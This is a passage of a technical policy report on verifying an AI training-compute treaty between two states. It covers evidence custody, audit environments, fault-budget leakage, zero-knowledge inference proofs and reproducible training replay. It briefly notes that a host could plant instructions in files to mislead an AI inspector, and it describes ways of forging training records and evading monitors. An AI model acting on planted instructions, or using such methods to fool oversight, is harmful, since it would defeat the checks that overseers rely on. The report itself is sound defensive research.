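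If the Karaj cameras had sent a hash of each hour's footage to Vienna, the IAEA would have known exactly which hours were missing and could have authenticated any footage that turned up later. A second copy in another Iranian building might have survived the attack. But neither measure would have given the inspectors access to the footage.

State A and State B could copy the basic arrangement by locking A's checkpoints in a vault that both sides seal. They should keep a second set at another site so that one fire or attack can't destroy both. Cankaya's draft also advises against relying on seals alone when the opponent is a state, and assumes continuous physical monitoring with cameras, sensors or guards.

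### An encrypted copy abroad

To stop A from destroying the evidence, B could hold the copy, encrypted with a key that only A has. The encrypted file would then survive a bomb in A's data centre or an order from A's government. But A could still refuse to provide the key or say it had lost it, so A would have as much control over access as Iran had.

B also can't tell whether the encrypted file contains a checkpoint or random data. A can address this by encrypting each of its 1,000 checkpoints under a separate key. B picks 50 at random, A enters those keys in the secure audit environment, and the computers there compare the contents with the deposited hashes. The odds are the same as for the routine requests, so the check would probably detect faking if many checkpoints were fake, but would probably miss a single fake.

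The greater danger for A comes later, because A cannot renew the encryption on a file B already holds the way an archive can renew its digital signatures before an old scheme fails. B might copy the file without leaving a trace and wait until someone finds a way to break the cipher. By then the model may have no commercial value, but it will still be dangerous if it can help people build weapons. Cankaya's draft avoids this risk by keeping confidential data inside the host's facility.

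### Splitting the key among five states

A and B could also divide the key so that neither controls it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979, and companies now use it widely to protect important keys. It relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Suppose the key is the number 12. Inside a device that all the parties have checked, a program picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and computes

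f(x) = 12 + 7x + 3x² mod 29.

It gives State B the value f(1) = 22. Three other states, C, D and E, get f(2) = 9, f(3) = 2 and f(4) = 1, and State A gets f(5) = 6. The program then deletes the key and the random numbers. B, C and D can together recover the key, because

f(0) = 3·22 − 3·9 + 2 = 41,

which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 29. B and C alone learn nothing, since for every possible key from 0 to 28 there is a parabola that fits their two values. Real keys are much longer numbers, but the method is the same.

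In this example, B, C and D recovered the key without A. If B also has the encrypted file, the three of them can take A's weights, and A may never find out that they combined their shares. If the treaty makes A's share necessary, nobody can take the weights without A, but A can block every retest.

Changing the number of shares required only moves the problem around:

| Shares required | Other states whose shares B needs to open the copy | Other states that must join A to block it |
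|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 4, including A | 0 |

The two numbers always add up to four, so any extra protection against theft makes obstruction easier. A three-of-five split protects equally against both, but whether it works as a compromise depends on who C, D and E are, and A will not accept three of B's allies.

The parties can make theft harder by storing the encrypted file away from the states that hold the key. If it stays in a vault in State A, the others can't take the weights even with the full key, but A can keep them out of the vault. If a sixth state stores it, theft would require that state to take part or let the file be stolen, so A would be relying on that state's honesty and security.

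B could answer some questions with only part of the file. The lineage test by Bin Adil and Aamir uses no more than about 2% of a model's weights. If B kept that 2% of A's final checkpoint, about 20 gigabytes, it could test whether a defector's file was related to the declared model, but it couldn't use the fragment to run the model or determine whether A had trained past the limit. A would still want evidence that the fragment was of no use to a rival.

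### Retention periods in AI law

Current AI laws require companies to keep some records, but not the ones that matter most for a compute limit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. These duties do not apply yet.

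These logs record events while the system is in use, not during training. The technical documentation must state the computing resources used for training and include dated and signed test reports. Audit artifacts are therefore the best protected of the three kinds of evidence. The compute figure is the company's own statement, and the Act doesn't require anyone to keep checkpoints. The nearest equivalent is a rule that, after a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

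California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, lets developers redact sensitive passages in the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years.

A treaty would need its own retention periods, and six months would be far too short. The IAEA still had a use for Iran's 2021 recordings two years later. Hashes take up so little space that the inspectorate can keep them indefinitely. The host could keep all its checkpoints for a few years and then delete some, as long as an accusation immediately stops further deletion. Usage records are harder to handle because they contain private conversations, and European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

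State A may want to keep more than the minimum, because a complete series of checkpoints, with hashes deposited when each was saved, is its best means of rebutting the supposed defector's file.

### Whether anyone can verify deletion

Somebody will eventually have to delete a copy. A will want B to delete its duplicate once a dispute is over, and if A did train past the limit, B will want A to destroy the extra checkpoints.

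Inspectors can use timed memory wipes like those Amodo has tested to verify that a machine no longer holds a file. Cankaya's draft mentions physically disconnecting the machine as one way to stop another machine from responding in its place. The draft does not settle what a host could hide in the spare capacity of flash storage, which a wipe may not reach. A 30-terabyte drive that kept 7% of its space in reserve could hold 2.1 terabytes there, enough for a checkpoint with a trillion weights.

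Physical destruction requires no deadline or knowledge of spare capacity, because both sides can watch a shredder destroy the drives. But wiping a machine or shredding a drive shows only that that one copy is gone. Deleting the key to an encrypted copy is quicker but even harder to verify, because someone can write a 32-byte key on a piece of paper.

The parties can therefore verify deletion only if custody has been complete from the start. If a checkpoint entered an isolated set of computers on A's site, and both sides watched every cable and every person until the drives were shredded, A has good reason to believe that no copy remains. B can't have that confidence about the extra checkpoints from A's training run, because they were on A's own machines for weeks before anyone asked about them. B can check that A's monitored data centres no longer run the forbidden model, but not whether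 A has kept a copy on a disk elsewhere.

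## Analysis on the host's territory

On-site analysis is preferred for chemical samples, though they reveal little about the host when sent abroad. It is close to necessary for unpublished weights, because a copy of State A's checkpoint would permanently give State B the whole model.

An AI inspectorate also gives up less than a chemist does by working on site. A portable mass spectrometer is less capable than a laboratory one, whereas computers in State A's building can run the same analysis as computers in State B. But B has to be able to trust the results, and A has to be sure that B learns nothing else from them.

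### What may leave the site

Some of the evidence can travel. It depends on what a recipient could do with it apart from checking the treaty.

| Evidence | Can it leave? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signed custody entries | Yes | They fix what a file said without showing it |
| Audit scores | Usually | A few numbers reveal little, but thousands of scores on chosen inputs could reveal more |
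| Single entries from a training log | After the host has reviewed them | They may contain settings or hardware failures |
| A whole training log | Perhaps after some years | It helps rivals train their own models |
| Model outputs from an audit | Case by case | Some may be dangerous in themselves |
| Users' conversations | No | They are private |
| Checkpoints and training transcripts | No | Anyone who has them can run the model |

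For everything that stays on the host's territory, the parties need to agree on a narrow claim that the analysis will confirm or reject. Amodo gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, such as the claim that the model running on certain chips has passed certain tests. Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some verification tools can check only one kind. States A and B might choose this claim: "The file with this hash has 500 billion weights, and the ten training segments that B selected give the recorded results."

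Harack and colleagues list a tradeoff between transparency and security among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. The more B sees, the more certain it can be, but the more A has exposed. A secure audit environment is an attempt to soften this tradeoff by having machines process all the material while showing people almost none of it.

### Inside a secure audit environment

Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a detailed design that nobody has built yet. The design places at least three small clusters of computers inside the host's data centre. State A trusts one, State B trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. Each cluster has its own air gap, with no outside connection except a few controlled links. The clusters come from different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely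 to affect them all. Together they might fill only three server racks.

An audit begins when B sends in the hashes of the evidence it wants to examine. The hashes travel over a one-way optical link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the receiving end. A watches the link through splitters and would notice any light coming back.

A then supplies the files that match the hashes and the details needed to repeat the work, such as chip type and software versions. Splitters deliver the same inputs to every cluster, and each cluster checks the files against the hashes.

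All the clusters now run the same analysis. They first re-execute the recorded computation, which helps only if different machines can get identical results. They then apply the treaty's rule, for instance by checking whether the model is on an approved list.

Re-executing part of a large model requires fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to check completely. Each party therefore pairs them with a simple device of its own. This device hands out the work, checks that both states have signed each program, and compares the results. The fast chips do the arithmetic without receiving the host's claimed answer. A research prototype called TrustGuard divides the work in a similar way. Its small "sentry" holds back an untrusted processor's output until the sentry has repeated the relevant arithmetic. The sentry's design is only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough to prove mathematically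 that it works correctly. But TrustGuard relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts, so it doesn't test the arrangement between rivals.

A verdict leaves the environment only if the clusters agree on it. It passes through A's retransmitter in view of both sides, as the hashes from the network taps do. A's equipment can also delay the verdict by a random amount, because its timing could carry information.

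If the clusters found nothing wrong, the message contains only the hashes that B asked about. Otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. B might learn that the fourth and seventh training segments did not match A's records, but not what was in them.

Checking some rules takes judgement, such as deciding whether a month of conversations includes a banned use. The clusters could run an AI inspector for these rules. Cankaya's draft describes one protocol, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A host could try to mislead the model by planting instructions in the files. An AI inspector can also be wrong even if nobody cheats, and readers of the draft worried that frequent false alarms would lead inspectors to ignore real ones.

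### What verdicts and faults can leak

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, but B may be able to ask many questions. If B could choose them freely, ten answers would be enough to identify which of 1,024 possible values A used for a training setting. A therefore needs a say in which programs run and how often.

State A's one-terabyte checkpoint contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 100 one-bit verdicts a day, B would need more than 200 million years to extract it. A 256-bit encryption key would take only three days. The model is therefore fairly safe from this kind of leak, but the host should worry more about short secrets and keep them out of the environment altogether.

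Faults are harder to control. Suppose B has rigged its own cluster, which has A's files in its memory during the audit. The cluster can't send the files out, because A would see the message and the cluster's output wouldn't match that of the others. But it can give a wrong answer, which makes the comparison fail and prevents a verdict from being released. If B's engineers rigged the cluster to do this whenever a certain bit of a secret is 1, B can learn that bit from whether a verdict comes out.

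Cankaya's draft proposes that the parties agree on a maximum rate of faults, a fault budget, and investigate if B's device exceeds it. They can't set the budget at zero, because real hardware fails too. How much a budget helps depends on the number of audits as well as the number of faults, since the timing of a rare fault also carries information. If B's device takes part in N audits and may fail in at most k of them, it can leak no more than

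log₂[C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, k)] bits,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i audits out of N. Over 1,000 audits, a budget of one fault allows about 10 bits, three faults allow 27, and ten allow 78. Without a budget, the device could leak 1,000 bits, enough for several encryption keys. These figures assume that every audit otherwise ends in the same verdict.

A can also abuse faults by having its cluster disagree whenever a verdict would be damaging, so that no damaging verdict is released. The parties could let two clusters out of three decide, but then B and the third party could release something that A's cluster had rejected. The draft requires agreement and treats any disagreement as a reason to investigate. This protects A's secrets better than it protects B's access to the truth, and B would want the investigation to have a deadline.

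Information might also escape by radio, sound or the power lines. In A's main data centre, the concern is that A could secretly use its own chips, and Cankaya considers it realistic to reduce such hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second. That is still too much for the audit environment, where B's programmable machines handle A's secrets. A channel of one kilobit per second could leak a 256-bit key in a quarter of a second, although the checkpoint would take about 250 years. The audit environment therefore needs much stricter shielding, which is more practical for three racks than for a whole data centre.

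### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on the same problem. Inspectors may want to confirm that an object in a container is a warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal secrets about its design. A system called an information barrier takes the measurement and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed.

Cankaya's draft describes two of these systems. CIVET analyses a radiation detector's readings with software that the two sides developed together, running on simple hardware that both can inspect completely. The inspectors see only "go" or "no go". TRIS does much the same with custom hardware, which performs one specific operation on a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

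Information barriers are a useful precedent for the minimal verdict, but a less useful one for the system that produces it. A warhead measurement is small and the calculation never changes, so simple electronics can handle it. The audit environment has to run huge models and new programs, which is why Cankaya uses several machines with different owners instead of one machine that everyone trusts. An information barrier also can't verify that the host has presented the right object, so B has to choose the file by a hash that its own recorder captured.

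### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment combines the confidential computing and attestation that some AI chips already offer. State A could load its checkpoint into the chip's protected area, which even the computer's owner can't read. Both states could approve the analysis program, and the chip would sign the verdict. This would be far simpler than using three clusters with splitters between them.

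The drawback is that B would have to trust the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among this approach's severe security problems and add that states may have to replace insecure chips. In a draft, Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to withstand a foreign government, or their own. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that designing, certifying and deploying chips made for verification would realistically take six to ten years.

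Trusted execution environments are sensible when the parties already trust the same manufacturer, for example when a government audits a company in its own country. Between A and B, they could add a layer of protection, but B shouldn't accept a verdict that depends on them alone.

### A jointly trusted data centre

The two states could also analyse the evidence at a separate site that they guard together. Baker and colleagues call for research on "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. The clusters would check whether a host has declared its work accurately.

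A shared site would free B from depending on A's building. A single site would also be easier to protect thoroughly than one in every data centre, since secrets can leak from each additional audit environment. But A would have to send its files there, and encrypting them would leave A with the same long-term risk as an encrypted copy abroad. Cankaya's draft leaves open which transfer method the authorities would consider secure enough. The country where the site stands could also seize it.

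These risks seem acceptable for old training logs and most audit artifacts. A state seems unlikely to accept them for its best model unless both states put equally valuable models in the same place.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make it unnecessary for any of B's machines to handle A's secrets. It is a piece of data that convinces its recipient that a statement is true without revealing why. For an AI model, the statement could be

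"I know weights w such that H(w) = h and C(x, w) = y."

Here h is the commitment that A deposited earlier, H is the method that produced it, x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, and C is the calculation that turns a prompt and a set of weights into an answer. B learns that the committed model gave this answer, but does not learn the weights w.

The method is possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that

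M = (1 2 / 3 4) times N = (5 6 / 7 8) equals P = (19 22 / 43 50),

where a slash separates the rows. B picks a random column of numbers, say r = (1, 2). Multiplying N by r gives (17, 23), and multiplying M by that gives (63, 143). P times r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If A had written 51 in place of 50, the last number would have been 145. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps, and the check takes about 300 million. A false claim can survive an unlucky choice of r, but this becomes extremely improbable when r comes from a large enough range. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and add commitments and random masks, so that B never sees the matrices.

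Producing the proof is still much slower than running the model. The usual reference point is zkLLM, a system from 2024. It took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single forward pass (one run from input to output) on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters (weights).

Several groups have since improved on this. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, whose proofs hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with AI pacing rules as a possible use. FlashProve works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses 16.15 billion for any one token. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 chip to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt, plus about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Pogorelec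 (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, not just one. With a 32-billion-parameter model on a single chip, the system handled 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

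For audit artifacts, the most relevant system is the one in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to prove a test result. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass. The developer then proves the score. *zkLLMPoT* reports a total of 131 seconds for the main operations on a 13-billion-parameter model, calculated by adding separate measurements.

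| System | Parameters | What the timed proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | one forward pass on 2,048 tokens | 803 s | yes |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | main operations of a test on 512 tokens | 131 s | yes |
| Anthropic | 400.7 billion (16.15 billion per token) | one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | yes |
| Solberg | 32 billion | all of a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 s | no |

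The times come from different chips and cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They do indicate that proofs for large models now take minutes, which is fast enough for random checks. FlashProve is faster in batches, where Solberg reports about 111 tokens per second, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token prompt. At that speed, one H100 could prove 3,000 randomly chosen records in about eight hours, though each proof would check only one token by default. If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of that size would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. State A's model uses all of its 500 billion weights for every token. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights used, the same chip would need about ten days for the 3,000 records.

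Hosts that can accept some disclosure can use faster methods. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that opens only a sampled path through the calculation. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof on the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each lightweight proof reveals some of the weights, so the method is poorly suited to a secret model.

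Most of these systems also require developers to convert the model first, because the systems work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips normally use rounded decimals. The converted model behaves a little differently. In Solberg's test, its most likely next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions. A proof about the converted model is evidence about A's service only if A uses the converted model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from models that companies run unmodified, but it needed 450.2 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that its proofs hide everything was unfinished.

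State A and State B disagree about how long State A trained the model, which a proof of an answer or a test score doesn't show. Proving an entire training run takes far more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would require about 500,000 times as much computation as training alone. At that rate, proving State A's 145-day run on the same chips would take nearly 200,000 years.

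Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of the training operations. Before training, the developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, and network taps would record hashes of the traffic between servers. An auditor would then pick a step, and the developer would repeat it and prove that randomly chosen operations agree with both sets of hashes. The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic the chips actually performed, without revealing the model's design.

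The blueprint estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a large run, mostly because the chips would have to calculate in a strictly repeatable way. It also estimates that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. Neither figure comes from a working system. The blueprint lists thirteen open problems and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models such as Llama 4 that use only part of their weights at a time. Even a complete proof would apply only to the run that A committed to, so a second run on chips without taps would go undetected.

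Where zero-knowledge proofs work, they have an advantage for custody. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes, and anyone with the commitment can check them years later without access to A's site. Third countries could therefore test the claim themselves instead of relying on B's inspectors. Cankaya's draft treats proofs as a backup until they mature. Based on the 2026 results, they look ready for trials on questions about a model's answers and test scores, but questions about training still need the audit environment.

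### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) places these options in a political setting. It discusses how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, and distinguishes three approaches to checking them: oversight, proof and infrastructure. It treats the three as complementary and notes that the mechanisms differ in maturity.

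The secure audit environment fits that view because it combines all three. People watch the racks and cables, computers produce evidence about a specific claim, and the taps and optical links are infrastructure the parties must install beforehand. If zero-knowledge proofs replaced the clusters, B would still need the taps to tie the committed file to a machine, and inspectors to guard the taps.

Shih and colleagues also stress that the two countries would have to develop the mechanisms in a way both can trust. Even if an audit environment designed in State B were sound, State A's engineers would have good reason to look for a trap.

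### The host's control of the building

The strongest argument against analysis on the host's territory is that the host, State A, controls the site's doors, electricity and staff. Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of the Karaj workshop for months without having to break a seal. State A could likewise cut the power to the audit environment on the day of a challenge it wanted to avoid.

A can stop an analysis much more easily than it can falsify one. To obtain a false "compliant" verdict, A would have to take over B's cluster and the third party's at the same time and make both produce the same plausible answer. If A merely switches them off, B notices immediately that no verdict has arrived. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, or presume that the host is hiding something, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

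In Cankaya's draft, inspectors would continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which devices those people touch, and the cabling of B's equipment. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds. The guards would come from different backgrounds and watch one another, which makes it harder for either state to recruit a whole team.

These measures don't have to stop every conceivable attack. The draft assumes that A wants to remain in the treaty while cheating, and is deterred if

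probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

The assumption that an attacker of this kind has to stay hidden every time is reasonable for a state with a lot to lose, but it fails if A is about to leave the treaty anyway. A could also build a copy of the audit environment and practise on it in secret until an attack worked reliably.

Some practical questions remain open, including how to install each party's machines and power them safely. Cutting the power line can switch the machines off, and data could leak through it. A filtered supply with batteries might at least let B's cluster finish its work and record the interruption.

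B can also use sources that don't require access to the building. Baker and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need less preparation than new hardware, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The host's incentives may matter more than any lock. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres because the technical tools aren't ready, and that such tools would let the data centres turn back on. A treaty could apply the same logic to each site by allowing State A to operate its chips only while the audit environment is working. State A would then lose the use of its own data centre if the audit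 environment lost power.

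## Independent laboratories and repeatable results

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. A second laboratory adds confidence only if the two would agree when both are right and are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two laboratories that re-execute the same AI computation often get slightly different numbers, even though computers do arithmetic by fixed rules. A host could use these differences to explain away a real discrepancy.

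### Why the same computation gives different numbers

AI chips store numbers with limited precision and round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

In the first line, rounding wipes out each small number in turn. In the second, the small numbers add up to enough to survive.

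A large language model performs billions of additions for every token, and the software splits long sums among many parts of the chip. How it splits them can affect the result, and depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch size as the largest source of differences. A service handles larger batches when it is busy, so the same question can get a different answer a minute later. This also happens on ordinary processors, according to a Thinking Machines Lab analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

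*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how much the numbers a model computes from a text changed with the batch size. The largest change was about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, even a change this small can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that put the same question to a large model 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

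### Replaying an answer bit for bit

Most of this variation disappears if the second laboratory knows how the first computation was organised. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists five facts the host has to record: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so the host has to log just one extra number per step.

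With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical results, even on chips of the same type at two cloud companies. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. Their software added partial results in the order the chip finished them, and that order varies unpredictably.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests with a model of 4 billion weights, it exactly reproduced one of the model's two main types of building block for four types of Nvidia chip. For the other, more complicated block type, it matched all 71 million values compared. A laboratory could therefore check an answer from an Nvidia chip without owning one or trusting its maker.

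Rounding errors then become useful evidence, because the last digits usually change if the host uses different software or adds undeclared requests to a batch. But the experiments covered only Nvidia chips and models answering questions. Training involves further operations, some of which add numbers in an unpredictable order unless the developer chooses a repeatable alternative.

### Settling a disagreement with Verde

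Another approach is to make every computer add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps. It carries out sums in a fixed sequence when their order affects the result, and still divides work among the parts of a chip when order makes no difference. On Nvidia A100 chips, this added 58% to 126% to the time two Llama models needed for answering or training.

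Once honest laboratories always get identical results, a referee can settle a disagreement without repeating the whole computation. Suppose two laboratories replay a training run and end with different weights. Each sends the referee hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The laboratories then replay the interval before that checkpoint, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat the process until they find the single training step where their results diverged. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds cover a run of a million steps, and each laboratory repeats only about 1% of the training.

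The laboratories then compare hashes for each operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee carries out the first disputed operation to see who was wrong. This takes roughly a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model, so a third state without a large data centre could act as referee between State A and State B. The referee would need to see the inputs to the operation, which may include some of the weights, so its computer would have to be in the secure audit environment.

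Verde finds the correct result if at least one laboratory is honest. If both are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, Verde does not detect the error because it only investigates disagreements.

### Comparing answers statistically

When exact replay isn't possible, laboratories can test whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors. Karvonen and colleagues do this using the seed, a starting number that determines all the random numbers used to generate an AI answer. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A laboratory with the same seed gets the same noise, so it should nearly always choose the same token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

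For each token, the laboratory calculates

difference = total for its own top token − total for the token the host reported.

If the laboratory's top token has a total of 9.2 and the host's has 9.1, rounding could easily explain the mismatch. If the host's token has a total of 5.0, something else is probably wrong. The laboratory averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with results from computers known to be trustworthy.

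About 300 tokens were enough to separate the original models almost perfectly from copies compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes took thousands. When the researchers accepted several types of hardware as honest, the method missed two small changes to how one model chose tokens, because doing so widened the range of acceptable differences. A treaty that lets hosts use any hardware therefore makes cheating harder to detect.

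### Checking that a transcript led to the weights

State B wants to know how A's model was trained, so a laboratory also has to check the training transcript. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed re-executing training to settle who owns a model. The owner keeps the checkpoints and a record of the order of the training data, and a checker repeats some of the steps between checkpoints. Researchers later constructed false records that passed the check and took less computation to produce than honest training.

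A treaty needs a stronger test because a state may be willing to spend more on deception than on the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to resist such an opponent. They rejected repeating every run in full, since a government would need as much computing power for its audits as all developers combined. Instead, they look for signs that each checkpoint came from the data listed just before it. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, which they measure as

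memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the text in question.

The value should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trains on that text. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the data or invented the checkpoint. This test needs only a small sample of the data, so laboratories can apply it to every segment and rerun only the suspicious ones.

Choi and colleagues also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the data order. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose starting weights or an order that leads to the desired model. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation, which for State A's run would be nearly two days on its 20,000 chips. They caught all the known attacks the researchers considered, but no proof rules out new ones. They would also probably miss a change to a few training examples.

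Two systems from 2026 re-execute randomly chosen segments and allow for rounding differences. One of them, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), checks the further training of existing models. It compares gradients, the calculated directions in which training adjusts the weights, because later operations can hide a deviation by the time it reaches the weights. Su, Yao and colleagues based the limit for acceptable differences on the normal differences they measured between ten types of chip. The method detected every attack in the trial and added 14.3% to the computation. It assumes that most members of the checking committee are honest. It also deters cheating with a deposit that the developer can lose, but a state that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept the loss.

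*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to its checkpoints before anyone knows which segments the checker will draw. It also tested whether training statistics could reveal false runs. They exposed some kinds of tampering, but fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics evaded every statistical detector in the trial, and only re-execution caught them. The networks had at most 500,000 weights, a millionth of the size of A's model.

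Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) give the most convincing demonstration of exact replay for training in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100 chips for about a month, using an extended version of RepOps. They fixed the order of the data and of every sum, including sums across machines, and published a hash for each training step. Anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits, even with a different make of processor.

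The training took about five times as long as it would have with optimised standard software. At that rate, State A's 145-day run would take two years. Most of the slowdown comes from making different types of hardware produce the same results. Laboratories that use the host's type of chip could require only that results repeat on that type, and Cankaya cites a report by DeepSeek that its own repeatable software has minimal overhead. But those laboratories would then all depend on the same chipmaker.

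| Work | What the checker compares | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | every bit | answers; exact imitation of a model with 4 billion weights | one logged number per step |
| Karvonen and colleagues | chosen tokens, statistically | answers from models with up to 30 billion weights | no extra computation for the host |
| Arun and colleagues | every bit | models with up to 8 billion weights, on single chips | 58% to 126% more time on A100 chips |
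| Donaghy and colleagues | every bit | complete training of a model with 1.6 billion weights | about 5 times the normal cost |
| Su and colleagues | gradients, within a limit | further training of language and image models | 14.3% more computation |
| Nguyen and colleagues | weights, within a limit | networks with up to 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining, mostly for the checker's own reference run |

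None of the training methods has been through a trial at anything like the size of A's run.

### How many random checks are enough

The sampling formula for the network taps gives the chance of catching a known share of false records. Inspectors also need to work backwards, from n clean checks to the largest violating share p that could still be hidden. To be 95% confident, they look for the p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

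(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 checks without a violation, inspectors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the records violate the rules. After 10,000 such checks, the limit is 0.03%.

A limit of 1% can still hide a serious violation. If one record in 1,000 violates the rules, the chance that 300 checks find at least one is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

By comparison, 3,000 checks achieve 95%. States A and B might agree to check ten training segments that B selects, but the resulting claim would be much weaker still. Ten clean segments would show only that less than about a quarter of the transcript is false.

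Many short checks are more informative than a few long ones. If A divides its run into 1,000 segments, re-executing 300 of them repeats 30% of the training. If the run consists of a million steps, re-executing 300 single steps takes only an hour on A's original chips, or a little over four days on 200 of them. But each check needs the complete training state from just before the chosen step, and A can't store a million checkpoints of 7 terabytes each.

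Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by drawing segments during training. The developer commits to the latest group of checkpoints, learns which ones the checker wants, and deletes the rest. However, this lets the developer track the draws. If it knows the total number of draws and sees that the checker has used them all, it can cheat safely for the rest of the run. The checker should therefore keep the total secret or draw from every group.

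If two laboratories each re-execute a different 300 steps and find nothing wrong, the limit falls from 1% to 0.5%. Re-executing the same 300 steps leaves the limit at 1% but shows whether their results agree. The inspectorate could give them mostly different steps and a few in common.

### Testing what a model can do

Re-running a computation has a correct result, but the result of testing a model's abilities depends on what the evaluators try. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis for Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contrasts testing whether a chemical substance is present with deciding whether an AI capability is dangerous. The second task requires judgement, which some older inspection procedures did not have to allow for.

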